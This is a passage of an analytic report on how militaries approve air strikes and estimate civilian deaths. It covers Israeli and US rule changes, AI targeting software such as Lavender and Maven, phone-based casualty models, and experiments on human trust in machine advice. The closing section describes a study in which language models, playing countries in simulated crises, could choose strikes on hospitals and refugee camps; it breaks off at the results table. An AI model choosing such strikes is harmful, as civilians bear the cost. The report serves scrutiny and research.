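Those 65 incidents are hard to reconcile with a strict limit of 20 and only a few exceptions. Senior officers may have approved more of the deadliest strikes than the Times learned about, or many of the estimates may have been too low. For example, a mid-ranking officer who expected 15 deaths could lawfully have approved a proportionate strike under the new authority, and the strike could then have killed 40.

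The number of strikes explains much of the toll. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, or more than 850 a day, compared with a known one-day high of 500 in Raqqa. Airwars reports that at least ten people died in just over a third of the fatal incidents in Gaza and just under a third of those in Iraq in March 2017, although its own counts for Iraq (46 of 85 incidents) would put the Iraqi share above half. The typical fatal strike in Gaza may therefore have been no deadlier than the typical one in Mosul, but there were about six times as many in a month.

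Records from Gaza are also much better than those from Mosul. Airwars found published names for 90% of the victims in Gaza but only 4% of those in Mosul, so it probably missed more of the dead in Mosul.

A comparison with earlier Israeli campaigns avoids some of these problems, because the place and the enemy are the same. An analysis on ReliefWeb, a UN information service, found that the average air strike killed more civilians in 2023 than in 2012 or 2014. The 2023 rate was still about half that of Aleppo and Mosul. The analysis suggested that either many bodies were still under the rubble or Israel's strikes were better aimed than Russian and Syrian ones.

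The rise since 2014 is consistent with the new order, but a change in precautions could also have contributed. The Times report describes, for example, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander who escaped an attack in 2014 after Israel gave a warning meant for civilians. In 2023 Israel struck without warning and killed him and 20 members of his extended family.

But the 2023 war differed from the earlier ones in its aims as well as its rules. Israel wanted to destroy Hamas, not just deter it, and had software that helped it produce targets much faster. The order also came on the first day, so there is no period of the same war under the old rules for comparison.

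### The American civilian-harm programme, 2022 to 2026

After the Kabul strike and a series of newspaper investigations, the Pentagon tried to protect civilians by adding staff instead of lowering a casualty cutoff. It adopted an action plan in 2022 and issued department-wide orders on reducing civilian harm in December 2023 (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*).

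About 200 people worked on the programme, around 30 of them at a new centre near the Pentagon and the rest at regional commands and special operations headquarters. They mapped where civilians lived and moved, checked no-strike lists, and studied past mistakes. Some argued against proposed strikes before a commander decided. Rose and Allam reported that the programme cost about $80 million a year.

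The programme's staff could not veto a strike, so approval authority stayed where it was. The programme aimed to give the approver better information, which would have helped more than requiring approval from someone of higher rank in several of the strikes that inquiries have examined. For instance, a commander might have learned that a building on the target list had become a school.

In early 2025 the Trump administration made two changes within weeks of each other. In February, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed central control over air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones. Under Biden, deliberate strikes of this kind had gone through the Joint Staff and the White House. The directive let commanders approve more of these strikes themselves and choose from a wider range of targets. Hegseth confirmed the change after CBS News reported it.

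An official told Air Force Times (2025) that the change was partly a response to White House involvement under Biden, which had slowed decisions and let terrorists get away. Another defence official told CBS News that the streamlined process could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of bad decisions and civilian deaths.

Authority may not have moved far down the chain of command. Hegseth described a strike in Somalia on 1 February as an example of "pushing authority down", but he said four-star officers or the Secretary of Defense should make such decisions, according to an official account on the 315th Airlift Wing's website. A four-star general is well above the colonels and one-star generals who approve many strikes in a large war. It is unclear whether every regional command received the directive. Lamothe reported in The Washington Post that battlefield commanders had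 new authority to act without the high-level approvals that Biden had required.

Hegseth also cut the civilian-harm programme. He first asked the commands to choose between losing 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the programme. Nine chose the option that kept the most people, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Only the Army, under a civilian appointee, agreed with closing it, arguing that it duplicated other work. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of attacking the wrong target. It asked to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but Hegseth left it with one. The whole programme shrank to about two dozen people.

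American strikes then increased sharply. ProPublica reported that even before the war with Iran, the US had carried out more strikes since Trump's return than in Biden's four years. In Somalia, New America, a Washington think tank, counted at least 125 strikes and up to 359 deaths in the first year of Trump's second term. Conflict monitors had recorded 21 strikes and 189 deaths there in 2024. Strikes rose about sixfold while deaths roughly doubled, so the average fell from 9 deaths per strike to about 3. These death counts include fighters, so they don't show how many civilians were killed.

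The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths rose from 2 in 2024 to 153 in 2025, but this rise is weak evidence about the new rules. Two strikes in Yemen caused most of the 2025 deaths, so a different decision about either one could have changed that year's total by about half.

Some former officials told ProPublica in March 2026 that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the harm. But in a later ProPublica article, current and former members of the programme said it was impossible to know whether a larger team could have prevented deaths in Yemen and Iran, though it could have made inquiries faster and more open. The second view seems better founded, because Hegseth cut the programme while it was still growing and nobody saw it work at full strength.

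American and Israeli forces hit about 17,000 targets in the war with Iran, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that of a few dozen allegations of civilian casualties, only the one at Minab matched an American strike. Bowman's sources described scores of incidents that deserved at least a first review, though many were probably caused by Israeli strikes. Central Command had one civilian protection specialist at the start of the war and added a handful later, so the military had little capacity to check.

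The programme may partly return. In April, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed setting the staff at 70 and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth consulted supported the plan, but he had not approved it by 31 August, and no decision appears to have become public since. In September, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had helped to found the group but sent no delegation.

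### More strikes or deadlier strikes

For four of the changes, there are enough figures to separate the number of strikes from the harm each one did.

| Change | Number of strikes or weapons | Total deaths | Deaths per strike or weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, tightened from about July 2011 | Down by two-fifths a month | Civilians: down by six-sevenths a month | Down by three-quarters |
| Afghanistan, loosened in 2017 (2016 and 2019) | Up more than fivefold | Civilians: up more than fourfold | Slightly down |
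| Gaza, loosened in October 2023 (compared with 2012 and 2014) | Much higher | Civilians: much higher | Up |
| Somalia, loosened in 2025 (2024 and the following year) | Up sixfold | All deaths: nearly doubled | Down by two-thirds |

Total deaths rose every time the limits were raised and fell every time they were lowered. After the two American changes that loosened the rules, deaths rose because there were more strikes, not because the average strike became deadlier. Gaza is the only case of loosened rules that did not follow this pattern.

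The American changes may have done harm even though deaths per strike did not rise. When several busy officials must approve each strike, staff propose fewer strikes and some targets escape. Removing those officials from the process lets a force attack more often, which is one of the main ways a looser rule leads to more deaths. The extra strikes can also lower the average, because many will hit minor targets, such as two men on a remote road, and kill fewer people than an attack on a headquarters in a town.

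Some of the extra deaths that followed looser rules would have happened anyway, because the governments that loosened them had usually already decided to escalate. Israel would have bombed Gaza heavily in October 2023 under its old rules, and the United States would probably have increased its strikes in Somalia in 2025 even if the White House had kept approving them one by one.

The comparisons are even weaker evidence on whether the approver's rank matters. Israel gave more authority to mid-ranking officers and raised the number of civilians they could put at risk in the same order. MacFarland gained authority as the permitted casualties rose, and Hegseth's directive also widened the list of targets. In Pakistan, officials applied a stricter standard and more review at the same time. If deaths change after such combined changes, the cause could be who decides, the standard that person applies,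 or both. The fall in deaths in Afghanistan after 2009 suggests that restricting what aircraft may bomb can reduce deaths without moving the decision to a higher rank.

The Pentagon probably has the data for a much better test. In Iraq and Syria, the permitted number of casualties varied from one city block to the next and could change within hours. Researchers could compare strikes on neighbouring blocks, one with a cutoff of 10 and the other with a cutoff of zero, on the same day and with the same aircraft and enemy. The comparison would be imperfect because commanders chose the blocks for a reason, but it would remove most of the differences between wars. Researchers would need the strike logs, the dates and boundaries of each permission, and a reliable count of the dead.

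## Machine-generated targets and casualty estimates in recent wars

Israeli analysts used to add about 50 new targets in Gaza to the military's lists each year. Once they had software to propose targets, the number rose to 100 a day, according to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff cited in a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. That is about 700 times the old rate, and each strike still needs a casualty estimate and someone to approve it. An army can respond by adding reviewers, letting targets wait, spending less time on each one, or automating the checks. Officers who served in the Gaza war mostly describe shorter reviews and automated checks.

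### Lavender and The Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting programs in Gaza are The Gospel, which proposes buildings, tunnels and other structures, and Lavender, which proposes people.

The Gospel combines the results of many algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. A former officer told the Post that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target list.

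*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, gives the most detailed account of the Lavender software. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a fighter. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in everyone else. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known fighter could raise a person's score, as could changing phones or addresses often.

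According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the method was probably "positive unlabeled learning", in which engineers give the software a list of known members and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from, its error rate is hard to know unless people check a sample by hand.

The officers said the military checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found the Lavender software right in 90% of cases. The military then let staff adopt the software's results without examining the intelligence behind them.

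The 90% accuracy figure applies only to the threshold the military used when it took the sample. Officers set the score that made someone a target, and a senior officer identified as B. said they lowered it on days when they were short of targets. The lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names. If 90% were correct, about 33,300 of them were fighters. But before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every fighter in Gaza. More likely, accuracy fell as the threshold did, or the military was using a broader definition of a fighter.

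### How long officers spent on each target

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a proposed target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it.

B. told +972 Magazine that early in the war he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked and reviewed dozens a day. He listened to a call to check that the voice was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human". The check could not catch the error he described as most common, where a fighter had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

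Other officers describe more careful checks. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that some units confirmed a target only after hearing the person talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a name in Lavender was enough. The Post reported that vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Its sources said that the military at first required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender result and later only one, and that some soldiers used none.

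These accounts are compatible if practice varied between units and from week to week, so B.'s 20 seconds shouldn't be taken as the average for the whole war. But several officers said in separate interviews that some strikes went ahead with almost no check of who the target was.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, gave a different account in a statement to The Guardian. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military had confirmed as targets. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each. It also told the Times that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

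The denial that such software exists is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The statement about procedures is more plausible, because headquarters can require independent checks even if hurried units skip them.

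### Estimating who is at home from phone signals

Once B. had heard a man's voice, he had permission to bomb if the casualty estimate was acceptable. The estimate was therefore the main remaining protection for people in the houses of many low-ranking targets.

Israeli officers had good ways to estimate civilian casualties before a strike. Some hacked the target's phone and listened to the conversations around him. Others traced the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the Times that staff often lacked the time for this, especially when the target was low-ranking.

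Instead, officers routinely used a statistical model. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated how many phones were working in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, and compared phone and internet use with prewar levels. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the sector around it:

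estimated residents = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's people still present

If half the people in a sector had left, a house that once had ten residents counted as having five. A source told +972 Magazine that the calculation was "completely automatic and statistical" and even produced fractions of people, according to a part of the magazine's investigation that Green Social Thought republished.

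### Why the model could be wrong about a single house

Such a model can be exactly right about a sector and badly wrong about every house in it. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with 10 residents each, and half of the 1,000 people leave. The model gives 5 people per house in all three of these cases:

| What the other 500 people do | Estimate for each house | People actually there |
|---|---|---|
| Half of every family stays | 5 | 5 in every house |
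| Half of the families stay, each in its own home | 5 | 10 in 50 houses, none in 50 |
| Everyone gathers in ten sturdy houses | 5 | 50 in 10 houses, none in 90 |

The first case is the least realistic, because families usually flee or stay together. In the third case, officers authorized to risk up to 20 civilians could approve a strike on any house in the sector, including one with 50 civilians inside.

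The estimate would still be right on average if the air force bombed houses at random, but Israeli officers were looking for houses with people in them. They used a tool called Where's Daddy?, which tracked phones and alerted them when a target entered his home. In the second case, a fighter who sleeps at home probably has his family with him, so the likely number of people inside is 10, not 5. Some fighters may have come back alone after sending their families south, but the estimate would still tend to be too low for the houses that officers chose to attack.

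On 16 November 2023, Israel struck the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military told the Times it was aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived in the house before the war, but by then dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside. At least 42 died. Most of the neighbourhood had left, so the model would have estimated that only a few people remained.

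With 16 prewar residents, the model could not have produced an estimate above 16 even if nobody in the sector had left, so under a limit of 20 the strike would not have gone to a more senior officer for approval. Eleven days before the strike, the military had lowered the limit to 10 for some strikes on low-ranking fighters, but it is unclear what limit applied to a strike on a tunnel. The military hasn't said what estimate it made for the house, and it did not answer questions about the model in its statement to the Times.

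The phone counts were unreliable too. Gaza had little electricity and frequent network failures, and a phone with a flat battery looks the same as one whose owner has left. If 80% of a sector's residents remained but half their phones were off, the model would show 40%. Reception had failed across Gaza a few hours before the Malaka strike, so even tracing each resident's phone might have suggested that the house was empty.

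A unit working on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza used a cruder version, a soldier told the Post. Its analysts divided the number of people in a district, estimated from phone signals, by the number who normally lived there. A building turned green on the screen at 25% occupancy or less, and the file could then go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that many children have no phone. This matters less in the model that compares phone use with prewar levels, because children without phones are missing from both figures. But Gaza had about 1.04 million mobile subscriptions for 2.3 million people before the war. At that rate, if the unit's analysts counted each phone as one person, a district that no one had left would show 45% occupancy, and one where 55% of residents remained would show 25% and turn green.

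The percentage of residents remaining is also a poor guide to how many people a bomb will kill. A tower block with 50 of its 200 prewar residents still inside would be green, at 25%, while a house with three of its six residents still inside would not be, at 50%.

The prewar figures may also have been old. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake, including population figures for the 620 sectors that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used these figures. If the model used them, its estimates left out a decade of population growth.

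Delays caused further errors, because officers often made the estimate hours before the bomb fell. In November 2023, a strike aimed at a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad killed two women. He had already left, and no one had checked his location for seven hours.

### Warnings about the model, and the case for using one

Two American officials told the Times that, from November 2023, senior officers of the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing catastrophically inaccurate estimates. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. Internal assessments recorded that little or no action was taken for at least several weeks.

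The military could have tested the model by counting the dead after each strike, but eleven officers said it rarely tried to, even when it reviewed an attack. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that staff skipped the usual check after strikes on low-ranking targets to save time, and sometimes didn't know whether the target himself had died.

There is a reasonable case for statistical estimates. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. However, the serial numbers could only show total production, not whether a particular barn held a tank. The article suggests Israel might argue that nothing more precise was feasible in the first days of the war in Gaza, and that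 a rough figure was better than none. But the article itself argues that drones watched all of Gaza around the clock, so it was usually feasible to look at a building before bombing it.

The 2015 US tables were also rough, but they used maximum population densities, while the Israeli model started from the normal number of residents and usually reduced it.

### Maven and language models in American targeting

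The main American program is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes, and people review the labels. Once a user selects a target, the program uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

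In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison covers only speed and staffing, so it doesn't show whether the small team would have noticed as many mistakes.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary words, search documents and get suggestions for what to do next. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude for this in the first phase of the 2026 war with Iran. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute because the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

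The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose weapons. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes.

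Other details come only from press reports, two of which The Decoder summarizes. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with exact coordinates and ranked them. The Guardian reported that Palantir's software also used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. In early March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026).

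Much less is known about casualty estimates. No official appears to have said whether Maven or a language model calculated them in Iran, or how the estimates determined who approved each strike. Palantir's documents, as CSIS describes them, list six basic functions. None is explicitly casualty estimation, but "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" could include it, and the list is incomplete. American analysts may have kept using the procedure described earlier while Maven found the targets.

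US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace alone doesn't prove that review was superficial. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 42 people could do in one 12-hour shift each, and planners had chosen many of the targets long before. But no single general could have read every file that day, and former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the people behind the software may be unable to keep up with it.

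An outdated entry reportedly kept the school in Minab on the target list, an error that can happen without AI. But a program that finds and ranks targets faster can make such errors more dangerous by leaving less time to discover them. Software can also help catch them, as the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed might have done.

### Evidence on whether the software reduced civilian harm

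The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. It does not appear to have published figures to support this. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reached a similar judgement but cautioned that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

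Some uses of software probably improved estimates. Image recognition applied to drone footage can count people whom a model based on phone data misses, and the Post's sources said Israel sometimes combined the two. Listening through a hacked phone could reveal children in the next room. B. said that after the 7 October attack he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious point about human judgement, but it concerns the choice of targets more than the estimate of who would die with them.

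For the United States, the best public data come from Somalia, where Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that it reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
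| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but Maven may not be the cause. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia nine months before the software arrived, so the first column includes strikes under both the strict and loose rules, while the second includes only those under the loose rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. The figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes noticeably safer, unless the looser rules hid an improvement.

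A case from Syria shows that software can be better than people at finding an object without helping them identify it. In October 2019, during the raid that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that American staff had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, their friend, lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

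### An AI assistant for assessing harm after strikes

The Pentagon's AI assistant for civilian-harm work is meant to speed up assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Turse learned of it from an unreleased Pentagon report in July 2026. The center had nine staff left by the end of 2025, and defence officials said they may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

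The assistant supports work that starts after a strike, so it has no part in choosing the target, estimating casualties beforehand or approving the attack. It could still help by sorting reports and finding those that match a known strike, since nine people can't read every report from a war with 13,000 targets. If staff compared the results with the original estimates, planners could correct their methods, which Israel and the United States have mostly failed to do. But if the assistant relies on aerial video, it will tend to miss people who died indoors, as human assessors have.

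### Whether target, estimate and approval were independent

A second check is most useful when it can fail for different reasons from the first.

| System | Who or what proposed the target | Casualty estimate | Approval | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Software, above a score that officers set | Often the phone-based model | Officers, some after a check lasting seconds | No, all three could depend on phone data |
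| The Gospel | Software, then an analyst | Automated tools, often using phone data | Senior officer for the target list, commander for the strike | Partly |
| Maven in Iran | Existing target lists and software, with human review | Method not public | Commanders, ranks mostly not public | Unknown |
| Pentagon harm assistant | Not involved | None before the strike | Not involved | Assesses the Pentagon's own strikes |

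If each of three checks misses one wrong target in ten and the checks fail independently, one wrong target in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). As many as one in ten can get past them if all three rely on the same faulty phone record.

That kind of failure could happen if a fighter gave his phone to his brother. The phone's history raises the brother's score in Lavender, the Where's Daddy? system reports that the phone is at home, and the officer hears a man's voice. The phone-based estimate would not reveal the mistake, because it only predicts how many people are in the house. A drone camera or a neighbour could have supplied information that did not depend on the phone.

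Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human analyst. A commander who wanted to question the software's findings more closely therefore could not identify them.

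## Experiments on how people judge civilian deaths and machine advice

Experimenters can give hundreds of officers the same hypothetical attack and see whether they agree, or change the source of the advice and see whether their answers change, whereas an inquiry into a real strike can examine only one officer's decision about one target. Because no lives depend on the answers, these experiments are better evidence of how people judge a written case than of how they act in a war.

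### How many deaths officers and experts accept

In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the rule of proportionality. According to *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article on the research, the participants were 289 scholars of the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens. All read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

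The 2020 study tested whether people's answers changed with the facts that ought to matter, whether they resisted bias, and whether experts reached similar answers. Scholars and officers, unlike the ordinary citizens, responded to the relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither the scholars nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves on how many deaths were acceptable. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that judgements about targeted killings responded to legally relevant facts.

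Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the difficulty is that nobody can specify the coefficient an officer needs to convert a target's military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. The team had hoped that experts would supply it.

This is a serious problem for any rule that sends the hardest cases to a senior person. Suppose a strike on a command post is expected to kill 12 civilians. Half of the available generals would accept up to 20 deaths for such a target, and the other half no more than 5. The casualty cutoff would always send the decision to a general, but approval would depend on which general was on duty.

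Requiring a second approval would still reduce the number of strikes. If colonels are divided in the same way and judge independently, a strike that needs only a colonel's approval goes ahead half the time, and one that also needs a general's goes ahead a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The extra approval would save some civilians' lives, even though the general's judgement is no better than the colonel's. But the general would be as likely to refuse a justified strike as an unjustified one.

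A survey about two scenarios leaves out the staff, lawyer and rules of engagement that might bring officers' answers closer together. Orders can also matter more than personal views. The Israeli officers in the study accepted fewer civilian deaths than the American officers, yet Israel's order of October 2023 let officers put far more civilians at risk than before.

Proposed remedies for the disagreement differ. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would concentrate on the steps an army takes before an attack and how it investigates afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article, proposes looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person acting. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, discusses a fixed numerical threshold for strikes on targets that software helped to select. The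 law would presume such a strike illegal if the expected harm exceeded the threshold. Experts would probably disagree about that number too, but they would have to settle it only once, and every commander would then face the same limit.

### Identifying aircraft with a human or machine adviser

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy deserves, and algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that deserves more trust. Either can lead to civilian deaths. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

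Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way. Participants who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were better calibrated.

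In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

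The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong advice. On the easier rounds, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Differences in skill may also explain it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

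Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than over-reliance. The 45% figure is probably misleading. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 easier rounds in which the design would have provided AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). So the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The researchers warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

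### Shooting decisions with AI labels on the screen

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put trainee officers in Australia in charge of a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone approached or walked past friendly personnel and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips carried a label like those that image-recognition software adds, and the label could be right or wrong. The trainee had to shoot or hold fire.

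The labels had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suspected that the first clips, which 54 trainees watched, were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred the video for another 27 trainees. They again found no significant effect, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

The object the person carried mattered much more. When a clear clip had a wrong label on the screen, trainees had an estimated 94% chance of deciding correctly about a man in uniform with a rifle, but only a 32% chance if he carried an oddly shaped camera, which means they shot him about two times in three. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Most trainees were confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

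Many said that they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. They would have seen mistakes quickly, because half of the labels were wrong. The AI in the aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time. Researchers need wrong advice to see who follows it, but people easily distrust software that is wrong this often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with tools that were consistently very accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen software identify 200 targets correctly may be much less likely to question its next label than a trainee who has just seen it mislabel a camera.

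### Approving strikes on a replica of a real system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, is the experimental study closest to an actual approval decision. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when the expected harm to civilians was high. It disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind the recommendation.

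People became warier of the machine as more civilians were at risk, which is encouraging for an approval system based on expected harm. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticizes legal scholars for assuming it without testing for it, but also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison measures only how much participants trust the AI relative to people. If they approved 90% of the strikes that human officers recommended and 80% of those that the AI recommended (both figures are invented), they would show algorithm aversion but might still be approving far too many strikes of both kinds. To find out, researchers would have to include files with known errors and count how many of those errors participants caught.

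It is also unclear whether the extra detail improves decisions. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, says the detail promotes more thoughtful evaluation. That would improve decisions if it helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. But if all the detail came from a single phone, as it could in Gaza, it would raise the approval rate without making the target any more certain.

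Participants also knew that researchers were studying them, and the experiment did not have them review dozens of targets a day for weeks. This may be why its results differ so much from some officers' accounts of approvals in Gaza that took seconds. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

Approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary, according to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in a comment on Schneier on Security, a blog by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. If so, the outcome of a review can depend on the reviewer as well as on the contents of the file, as in the study of proportionality.

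Senior American officers also seem to care more about civilian deaths than about most features of the technology. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary military AI systems that differed in nine ways, including accuracy, human control and casualties (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust fell by 0.31 between the lowest and highest levels of civilian casualties, while it differed by 0.11 between the least and most precise systems. Officers trusted systems that shared control with a human more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones.

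When Lushenko repeated a scenario later in the survey, officers' two answers agreed 87% of the time. Individual officers can therefore be fairly consistent even if they disagree with one another. However, these officers were rating trust in a technology and did not have to approve a strike.

### Language models that choose targets

Researchers have also let language models make the choices themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five purely civilian targets, among them a hospital and a refugee camp, and five dual-use ones, such as a bridge and a power station.

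Drinkall gave each of those ten targets a casualty value equal to the average toll of three real attacks from the previous ten years. The values ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Drinkall based the measure on the casualty cutoff in US doctrine.

| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 |
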